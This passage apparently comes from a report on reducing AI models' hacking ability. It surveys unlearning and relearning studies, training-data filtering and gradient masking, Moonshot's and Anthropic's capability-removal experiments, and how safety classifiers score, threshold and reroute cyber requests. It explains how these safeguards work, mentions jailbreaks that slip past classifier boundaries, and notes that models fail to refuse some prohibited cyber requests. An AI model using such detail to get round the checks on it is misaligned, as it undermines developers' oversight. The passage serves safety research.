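To estimate how much knowledge unlearning removes rather than suppresses, researchers collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year a treaty was signed and the year of an unrelated earthquake. They make the model unlearn all of these facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If the model also recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must have been in its weights all along.

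Most of the unlearned knowledge came back with retraining. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, including a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They counted only runs in which general performance fell by no more than 5%. In every case, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same training.

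That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still get about 42% of that score by guessing. A result of 88% would then mean that about four-fifths of the knowledge had come back, so the method would still have deleted little of it.

For hacking, the clearest figures come from Xiao and colleagues, who split the facts in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on their selection of WMDP-Cyber questions before unlearning, 28.7% after unlearning with RMU, and 54.6% after relearning. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 43%, 5% and 39%. RMU also lowered the model's score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 65.1% to 52.8%, so a developer who used it would have lost a good deal of the model's general knowledge and gained little lasting protection.

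Xu and colleagues found much the same with research abstracts and program code. One method cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on its strength, and relearning restored it to about 77%. They also had the models unlearn one set after another, up to a hundred times. Relearning did not restore what some models had lost, but these models had usually lost their general abilities too. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed permanent and did no wider damage, an outcome they call exceptionally hard to achieve.

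Training a model on harmless text can revive forgotten material even when the text is about something else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark that had supported the earlier view that the topics must be close. The benchmark's more relevant datasets were also larger, so the models had trained on them for longer. With equal training, most of the advantage of relevance disappeared. In one test, meaningless filler text in mock Latin revived about as much as text on the topic.

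Yoon and colleagues traced the effect to sentence structure. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors, then tested whether it would give their full names. Further training on sentences built like the unlearned ones, but about different people, brought back many of the names, while training on other facts about the same ten authors did little. On a scale of textual similarity from 0 to 1, the sentences about different people scored 0.45 against the unlearned questions, and the other facts about the ten authors scored 0.23.

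This suggests that the model had learned to avoid questions with a certain structure but still knew about the people. Yoon and colleagues reduced the recovery by rewording the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning. The recovery is a problem for developers because they can't tell from the topic of a customer's training data whether it will revive unlearned knowledge.

How well unlearning survives further training also depends on the method. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and related methods better resisted training on the forgotten subject, while RMU and related methods better resisted training on unrelated tasks. However, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed from Llama-3.2-3B by its method, JensUn++, did not resurface after further training on harmless data, which is a milder test than training on related facts.

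### Can the test itself put the knowledge there?

A relearning test relies on the extra training not supplying the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that the training sometimes does supply them. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on questions about some of TOFU's fictional authors. Phi-1.5 was released before those authors were invented, so its original training data couldn't have included them. Yet its accuracy rose significantly on questions about the other TOFU authors. The questions evidently share hidden regularities that help a model pick the right option.

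*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found the same weakness in a different way. A model trained on TOFU without the forget set still revealed a considerable amount of the information it had supposedly never seen, so correct answers after relearning on TOFU are poor evidence that a model kept the knowledge through unlearning. This problem affects the result of Yoon and colleagues less than most, because they counted an answer only if it contained the author's exact full name.

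Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests that leave the weights unchanged and search for a prompt that revives the knowledge. Such a prompt can itself contain answers. One earlier study had reached almost 55% on a biology test of about 1,300 four-option questions. Specifying one answer takes two bits, so 55% of the answers come to roughly 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, and the prompt could hold about 1,500 bits. To show that this could happen, Feng and colleagues produced a prompt that raised an ordinary small model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the model had undergone no unlearning and so had nothing to recover.

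They also object to the scoring. With a prompt of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the researchers took the letter it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when it had to write its answer. Relearning produced a similar gap, particularly after NPO, with the models regaining their accuracy at choosing letters but not at judging the text of the answers. Some of the reported recovery may therefore be a recovered ability to do multiple-choice tests.

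How much this weakens the case depends on each study's design. Xu and colleagues retrained their models on the forget set itself, so their figures partly reflect new learning. Deeb and Roger largely avoided the problem by testing on facts that the retraining data did not reveal. Their WMDP questions may still overlap a little, but the dates of some events are unlikely to teach a model the dates of others. Lee and colleagues avoided it altogether, since their never-trained model got the same Korean text and learned more slowly than the unlearned models. They also measured how well the models predicted text, which doesn't involve choosing answer letters.

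The amount of retraining also matters. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier test in which RMU had reduced a model's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on a tiny amount of harmless text then raised it to 62.4%. So little text could hardly have taught the model the answers to a thousand questions, and Feng and colleagues regard the result as a sign of weak unlearning.

They also don't argue that unlearning works. They think current tests may overstate or understate its success, and they describe their own experiments, on a few methods and academic benchmarks, as proof that the flaws exist. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust exact recovery percentages, especially from TOFU and letter-based scoring, but it doesn't account for the results of properly controlled experiments, in which the knowledge was clearly still there.

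These tests cover only factual knowledge, a limitation that matters more for hacking. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP because practising a skill on some problems improves it on others, which would spoil the comparison. Their method therefore can't show whether a model has lost the skill of finding bugs.

### Several layers of suppression

Researchers have used what they know about why unlearning fails to try to make it last. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single "inhibitor" that suppresses the whole forget set. Further training on any part of the set would then disable the inhibitor and bring back the rest.

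Layered unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors. It divides the forget set into groups, say A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Because the first round must suppress A while keeping B and C, whatever suppresses A can't depend on features that all three groups share.

Qian and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP questions, among others. The table gives the accuracy on one group of questions after further training on multiple-choice questions from another group.

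| Further training on | Tested on | RMU | Layered RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% |

Accuracy on group A stayed near the guessing level after training on C, which is an improvement. But the protection works in only one direction, because after training on A or B, accuracy on C was higher with layering than without it. Developers can't choose which part of a subject someone will train on. Even the best result weakened when the further training used running text instead of quiz questions, with accuracy rising from 26% to 36%.

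The method is also hard to scale. It needs careful tuning at every stage, and the model has to distinguish each group from every other, which means 3 pairs for three groups and 45 for ten.

### Leaving the shared directions alone

If relearning mostly repairs the directions that all text shares, unlearning should last longer when it changes other directions. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the shared directions from the activations before they compute the forget loss. Adding this step to RMU alone reduced accuracy on the cyber questions after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. When they combined it with two earlier techniques, accuracy was 25.9% after unlearning and 31.6% after relearning, and MMLU fell by less than half a point. With a correction for guessing, the relearned model had about a fifth of its original cyber knowledge, compared with nine-tenths under RMU.

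RepSelect, which Sondej and colleagues published in June 2026, applies the same idea to the weight updates. It runs through the forget set once, adds up the changes that unlearning would make to the weights, and finds the strongest directions in the total. It then shrinks these directions in proportion to their strength, so one that is ten times as strong as the weakest of them keeps a tenth of its size. The remaining changes are mostly specific to the forget set, and RepSelect applies them to the model in a single update.

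Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models with 8 to 16 billion weights and five datasets, including WMDP-Cyber. To make the comparison fair, they stopped every method once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. After relearning, they measured how far the probability of the forgotten answers remained below its level in the original model. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, RepSelect's reduction was at least 4 times that of the best older method, and in one it was 40 times. MMLU scores stayed within one or two points of the original model's.

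These multiples exaggerate RepSelect's advantage, because the other methods achieved very little under such a tight limit. In the biology test on Llama-3.1-8B, NPO and RMU barely changed the probability of the answers even before relearning. RepSelect's results on that test are still impressive in absolute terms. The probability of recalling a forgotten answer was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 after relearning.

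RepSelect was less successful at removing tendencies. In one case, the probability of each word fragment in abusive answers about animals was only 13% below the original after relearning. Sondej and colleagues argue that such reductions compound, so a 50-fragment answer would keep only 0.1% of its original probability (0.87^50). But this is the probability of one exact wording, and a model can express the same abuse in many other ways.

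RepSelect is the most promising of the methods that need little compute, with a run taking only 5 to 20 minutes. But it is still a method for removing answers, and for the cyber part, Sondej and colleagues measured forgetting on only 149 held-out questions. They also had no version of these models that had never learned the material to compare against. They could therefore show that less of the knowledge came back than with other methods, but not that the rest was gone.

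### Damage followed by repair

In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, the copy that started from random weights had not kept the language, so they tried the same thing with ordinary unlearning. They applied a standard unlearning method to a model, then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy its outputs. Developers already use such copying, known as distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Models trained this way resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they copied, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

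Starting from random weights means training a whole model again. To save some of the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, which starts from a damaged version of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. When $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and when $\alpha = 0.6$ each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. The damaged model is then trained to copy the outputs of the unlearned model from before the damage, until it has regained nearly all of the abilities it should keep.

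More damage made the unlearning more durable, but the repair then took more compute. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It also required labeling only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while perfect filtering requires labeling every document. However, these results come from the small language and arithmetic models.

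UNDO's advantage was smaller on a more realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with $\alpha = 0.25$, to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on the biology and cyber parts of WMDP. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly than after the usual unlearning alone, but UNDO did not clearly outperform other methods designed to resist relearning, and its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could afford more repair, but 60–80% of the cost of pretraining a leading model is a very large sum.

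UNDO also depends on how well the initial unlearning works. In the arithmetic test, a model unlearned with RMU scored 62% on the problems it should still solve and 6.8% on those it should forget. A model unlearned with another method scored 80% and 1.3%, and distillation worked better from that starting point. The repaired model learns whatever the unlearned model can still do, including any skills that attack and defence share.

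Sondej and colleagues think this work casts doubt on whether anyone can make unlearning robust after training, and they offer RepSelect as evidence that it can be done. The two groups tested durability against different baselines. RepSelect works on larger models and takes little compute, but its durability has been compared only with that of other methods and the original model. Lee and colleagues compared their method with models that had never learned the material, though mostly tiny ones. They think training a model to give the right outputs is probably not enough, because their bilingual model did so almost perfectly and still relearned Korean quickly. Robust removal may require damaging the whole network and then rebuilding what it should keep, and they expect developers to find the extra compute justified when removing a capability is critical.

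## Can a model be kept from learning to hack in the first place?

Unlearning begins after the model has learned what the developer wants to remove. Data filtering keeps the hazardous documents out of training, so the model never acquires the knowledge and a little further training can't restore it. Lee and colleagues made unlearning as hard to reverse as filtering only by redoing most of the training.

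In public tests, filtering training data has worked well on specialised facts about biology. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tried something similar with hacking in 2026, but most of the skill remained.

### Label, drop, train, measure

The developer first decides what counts as hazardous. Software then flags the hazardous documents in the training data, and the developer trains a model on the rest. To check whether this worked, the developer needs a second model of the same size, trained on the full data, and tests both on the hazardous subject and on general skills. Filtering has succeeded if the filtered model does much worse on the hazardous subject and equally well on general skills.

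Most of the difficulty is in the labels. Training data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers rely on keyword lists and small, cheap models. Two numbers describe how accurate such a filter is:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents flagged}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hazardous documents flagged}}{\text{all documents flagged}}$$

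*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biology filter with 98% recall but only 44% precision. If it ran on 10,000 documents, 100 of them hazardous, it would flag 98 of the hazardous documents, miss the other two, and also flag about 125 harmless ones.

Those 125 would be the harmless documents that most resemble hazardous ones, such as chapters from an ordinary virology textbook, so the model would mainly lose knowledge of related subjects. The developer could set the filter to flag fewer documents, but more hazardous text would then get through.

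### Filtering out biology

The filter in that example comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They wanted to keep models from learning the kind of biology that WMDP tests. Their models had 6.9 billion weights, when other public studies of filtering had stayed below two billion.

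The researchers filtered in two stages so that most documents would need only a quick check. A language model first picked out key terms from 24,453 scientific documents that the makers of WMDP had collected. The team ran the resulting blocklist of about 6,000 terms over more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* web page. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled documents, could then check the rest and restore those it classified as harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

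The researchers tried two strengths of filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter used the classifier in the last part of training, often called mid-training, when developers train the model on more specialised text. It dropped 5.0% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter. The researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same amount.

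The filtered models learned little of the unwanted biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated knowledge or common sense. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another test, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does.

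Filtering proved far more durable, though. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on biology text, more than ten times what methods applied after training had withstood. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. Some unlearned models, by contrast, recovered their knowledge after training on a tiny amount of harmless text.

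O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get. WMDP's fairly harmless questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and a genuinely dangerous collection would probably require rarer expertise.

They also found that filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, a weakness that further filtering could not fix. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered and unfiltered models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A search tool can supply missing facts in the same way. Circuit breaking helped by making models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood every test.

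The researchers also tried to go beyond filtering by training the filtered models on hazardous documents that a language model had rewritten with false biology. They hoped a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one, but the training often raised the models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models exploit patterns in the questions.

Anthropic published a test of its own in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured relative to guessing, and no loss of useful skills. Raw accuracy on the harmful questions fell much less, from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing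 gives 25%, the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering can preserve useful skills than that it can remove a strong capability.

Developers have since adopted filtering for this kind of knowledge, though they disclose little about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that companies keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright concerns. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several developers' public statements about filtering, and none gave precise details of what the company had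 removed, how much, or how well the filtering had worked.

### Removing fragments, and storing knowledge where it can be deleted

Removing a whole document from the training data also removes any harmless text in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens, the short fragments into which a model divides text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, but harmed other abilities less.

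Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. For the largest ones, Rathi and Radford measured a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much training compute to match an unfiltered one. The filtered models could still learn to handle medical questions the way a developer wants, so filtering doesn't rule out refusal training on the same subject.

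Shilov and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, looked for a method that tolerates wrong labels. Theirs, selective gradient masking (SGTM), leaves the hazardous documents in the training data but confines what the model learns from them to a few weights that the developer later deletes. It splits the weights into a small part, $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and the rest, $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. What happens next depends on a document's label:

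| Label | What training does |
|---|---|
| hazardous | changes only $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ |
| clearly harmless | switches $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ off and changes only $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ |
| uncertain | changes both, as in ordinary training |

When training is over, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$.

The method helps even with hazardous documents that nobody flagged, because once the small part has begun to specialise in the unwanted subject, unflagged documents on that subject mostly change that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the small part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than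 1% of the unlabelled Spanish. A plain filter with the same labels would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped only the biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one, but it took the equivalent of 5–6% more training compute. With further training on biology, a model that had unlearned the subject through RMU caught up with an unfiltered model in 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each took 350.

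SGTM could also give a developer two models from a single training run, one with the small part for trusted users and one without it for everybody else. So far the evidence comes from very small models. Dangerous-capability tests such as WMDP would have been meaningless on them, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text.

It isn't clear whether hacking ability will be easier or harder to keep out of larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite work in which a roughly constant number of bad documents was enough to influence models of any size, so a larger model would need a more accurate filter. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels given enough pretraining compute. SGTM also leaked less in larger models, though the largest in that comparison had only 64 million weights.

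### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues note that when two other groups filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering can suppress precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

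Hacking includes some precise knowledge, but much of it is a skill that a model can learn from documents that have nothing to do with attacks. However intelligent a model is, it can't know what a particular laboratory experiment found unless it has read the result somewhere, but it can find a flaw in a program by reading the code carefully enough. During OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found two flaws that nobody had known about, so its training data almost certainly didn't describe them.

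To keep a model from learning this kind of reading, a filter would have to remove many ordinary documents about programming. A bug report often includes the exact input that made a program crash. The record of a repair shows the faulty lines next to the corrected ones. A university course on operating systems explains how programs arrange their memory, which programmers need to know to prevent memory errors and attackers need to know to exploit them. A model needs thousands of such documents to help the volunteer with her library, and they also teach it most of what the stranger wants.

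SGTM would run into the same problem in the model's weights. A model can keep Spanish and biology fairly separate from the rest of what it knows. But if it uses the same weights to debug a program and to look for a way into it, the developer can't delete the weights that it uses to find flaws without also removing its ability to debug.

The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found with biology abstracts also matters more for hacking. In their experiment, somebody had to supply the missing fact. Someone looking for a flaw normally gives the model the program's code, which contains most of the specific information the task requires. The model still has to understand the code, but that is the ability programmers pay for. Material for further training is also easier to find, because security researchers publish the details of many flaws so that others can learn to avoid them.

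A model also learns by practising on programming tasks, as well as from reading. A developer can leave out the security tasks, but a useful programming model still needs to learn to trace an error through a large program, run tools, and recover from a failed attempt several hours into a job. AISI has remarked that offensive skill may arise from general gains of this kind. If that is right, the model would get better at hacking with each improvement in its programming, even if the developer had filtered out every security document.

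### What a filter could still take away

A filter might still help, because finding an error is only the first step in an attack. Modern browsers and operating systems have protections that stop intruders from exploiting most errors, and getting past them takes specialised techniques that ordinary programmers rarely need. Such protections added 12 hours to Astra's attack on a browser.

Write-ups of such techniques are precise and make up a small share of all text about programming. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to suppress knowledge such as engineering facts. Removing tokens instead of whole documents might help further, since a developer could cut the working exploit out of a security report and keep the explanation of the error and its fix. The volunteer would hardly notice the missing material. A capable model could probably look up or rediscover much of it, but would take longer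 and fail more often.

There is also some evidence, though ambiguous, that a model can have strong general ability without being equally good at hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks, but a British government test found its cyber skills far behind theirs, as The Decoder reported. K3 lagged just as badly in mathematics, however, so it may have been a weaker model overall than the popular benchmarks suggested, with no particular gap in its knowledge of hacking.

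### Moonshot's removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is the closest thing to a direct test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with far more later training, including practice across "hundreds of downstream domains". As that training grew, Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company attributed some of this skill to security-related text scattered through the general mid-training data, and some to security tasks in the model's practice.

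Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it removed the security-related material from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. It apparently didn't repeat K3's pretraining, so whatever K3 had learned about security from its original data was probably still there. The experiment therefore tests removing security data only from the later part of training, which is less than O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

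Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model got the program's source code, the finished program and a short hint. It then had three attempts at each task to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Moonshot tested both the model it was going to release and a version trained without the removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives K3's score.

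| Model | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |

Comparing the released model with K3 would suggest that the removal had failed completely, because the score more than doubled. But K3 had also had much less training of every kind. The version with the security data makes it possible to separate the two effects:

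$$\underbrace{81.0 - 33.3}_{\text{net gain: } 47.7} = \underbrace{(90.5 - 33.3)}_{\text{all later training: } 57.2} - \underbrace{(90.5 - 81.0)}_{\text{removal: } 9.5}$$

Later training with everything included added 57.2 points, and removing the security data took back 9.5 of them, about a sixth.

That fraction may be too low, because giving a model three attempts pushes scores towards 100%, where they have little room to differ. If every task were equally hard and a model had a chance $p$ of solving it on each attempt, it would solve a share of $1-(1-p)^3$ within three. The scores in the table would then correspond to chances of about 13%, 54% and 42% per attempt, which means the removal cancelled a little over a quarter of the gain. This is only a rough estimate because real tasks differ in difficulty, but an attacker who can try just once would probably notice the removal more than the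 headline figures suggest.

The effect could also be smaller than it looks, or absent. All three scores are multiples of 1/21, as is the 85.7% Moonshot reported for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model. The test may therefore have had only 21 tasks, in which case K3 solved 7, the version with the security data 19 and the released version 17. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. If the two versions of K3.1 Pro were equally skilled and their six failures were split between them at random, one would beat the other by at least two tasks about two times in three. A test with 42 or 63 tasks could also produce these percentages, and would make the gap somewhat more convincing. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the jump from K3 at any of these sizes.

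The rest of that jump is harder to explain. General training is the obvious candidate, since a model that gets better at long programming jobs should also get better at building exploits. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis saw scores rise from 13% to 67% on a test of programming in a command-line terminal and from 58% to 95% on a cyber test. Scores on questions that depend more on knowledge and reasoning rose far less, with a gain of only two points in physics, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. So the new model had mainly got better at carrying out long tasks, and a filter on security documents would do little to prevent that.

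But Moonshot's filter may also have missed much of the security material. The company has not published how it identified the material, how much it removed or how accurate the labels were. A filter that missed a lot would leave the model nearly as skilled as before, even if security material had been the main source of its skill. To tell the two explanations apart, Moonshot would have to report what share of the material the filter caught, or repeat the experiment with filters of different strictness and see how far the score falls.

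The published results also don't show how much the removal weakened the model's general programming. Moonshot reported that the released model was about as good as Claude Opus 5.5 at terminal tasks, so the damage can't have been severe. To measure it properly, Moonshot would need to compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro on ordinary programming, as it did for exploits.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", rather than to make a model that couldn't hack. The company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights help organisations inspect their own software. By that standard, 81% may be acceptable, but it is still a high score for a model that anyone can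 now download. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's own tests.

The launch post also includes nothing about whether further training would restore the lost skill. The biology experiments offer some hope that it wouldn't do so quickly, because further training took a long time to restore what their filtered models lacked. But those models had never been trained on the material, while K3.1 Pro builds on K3's pretraining and kept most of the ability. Anyone trying to close the 9.5-point gap would start with a model that already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

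### Anthropic's attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

Half a year earlier, in April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and disclosed that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber skills, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. The announcement didn't describe a method, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic filtered documents, left out practice tasks or did something else.

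Opus 4.7 was less skilled at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that Anthropic was then sharing with only a limited group. Some of that difference may be due to the experiment. But Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, and a model that is worse at programming finds fewer flaws even if nobody has tried to limit its hacking ability. To show how much the experiment contributed, Anthropic would have needed to publish scores for an otherwise identical Opus 4.7 trained without it, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro. Anthropic didn't rely on the experiment alone, and released Opus 4.7 with automated safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests.

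## How do classifiers detect and deny cyber-offence requests?

Automated safeguards like those on Opus 4.7 control what reaches the user without changing the model's abilities. A safety classifier estimates how likely an exchange is to be dangerous and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The developer can correct the classifier or make it stricter without retraining the model.

Models also refuse many such requests by themselves, but not reliably. In a test Anthropic (2026) published on its Transparency Hub, Claude models worked as coding agents without extra safeguards. They received 61 cyber requests that Anthropic prohibits, such as requests to write malware, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of the time and Opus 5.5 refused 81.0%.

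### What a classifier examines

A classifier that reads the request can block it before the model does any work. But a request may be too short or vague to show what the answer will contain, so developers also run classifiers on the answer as the model writes it. These classifiers have more text to judge, and they can stop an answer partway. Anthropic evidently checks at both points, because its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists different charges for blocks that come before any output and blocks that come midstream.

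The checks also cover everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory. If the volunteer with the open-source library asks Fable to sort old bug reports and one of them contains an exploit, that file could trigger a block even though she typed nothing suspicious.

A classifier can also use the model's activations instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

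$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is a list of the same length that sets how much each activation counts, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until dangerous exchanges get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The model already computes $h$ to write its answer, so the probe adds only thousands of multiplications for each fragment of text, while a separate language model reading the same fragment could need billions.

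### Turning a score into a decision

The system compares the score with a threshold and blocks anything above it. Where the threshold should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the score is an accurate probability $p$ that a request is harmful. Let $H$ be the harm from answering a harmful request and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

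If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. It would therefore block requests with a 2% chance, even though 98 out of every 100 of them are harmless. Real classifier scores are less accurate than this example assumes, and nobody can measure the harm precisely. Still, a developer who worries about severe harm has good reason to block many requests that are probably harmless.

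Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look "very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifiers, and the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Under the formula, a model that is better at hacking should have a larger margin, because it can do more harm, which raises $H$ and lowers the threshold. Anthropic said it accepted the larger margin so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

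The margin also gives some protection when a jailbreak works. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow kind of request, and a jailbreak that gets just past the classifiers' boundary may reach only the material in the margin, which is unlikely to be harmful.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

After a block, the system can refuse outright or have another model answer. With Fable 5, the system normally reruns the request on Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation.

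The classifiers exist to withhold abilities that only the stronger model has, so a weaker model can answer the requests they block. Opus 4.8, the weaker model, has its own safeguards and may also refuse. For a user whose request was harmless, an answer from Opus is usually much better than none. This lowers $C$, the harm from a mistaken block, which justifies a lower threshold. If the fallback cuts $C$ to a quarter of its original value, the 1% threshold in the example drops to about 0.25%. Anthropic can therefore use a wider safety margin than a developer whose system only refuses.

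Companies that connect Claude to their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns only a reason for stopping. Users of Anthropic's apps can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

Anthropic tested how thoroughly the classifiers covered offensive tasks by running its cyber evaluations on Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned off, so blocked requests got no answer. Fable 5 made no progress on any task. The test included no attempts to evade the classifiers, so it shows how well they recognise undisguised attack tasks. With the fallback on, Opus 4.8 would have received the blocked requests and helped with any that it could do and did not refuse.

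### Training from written rules

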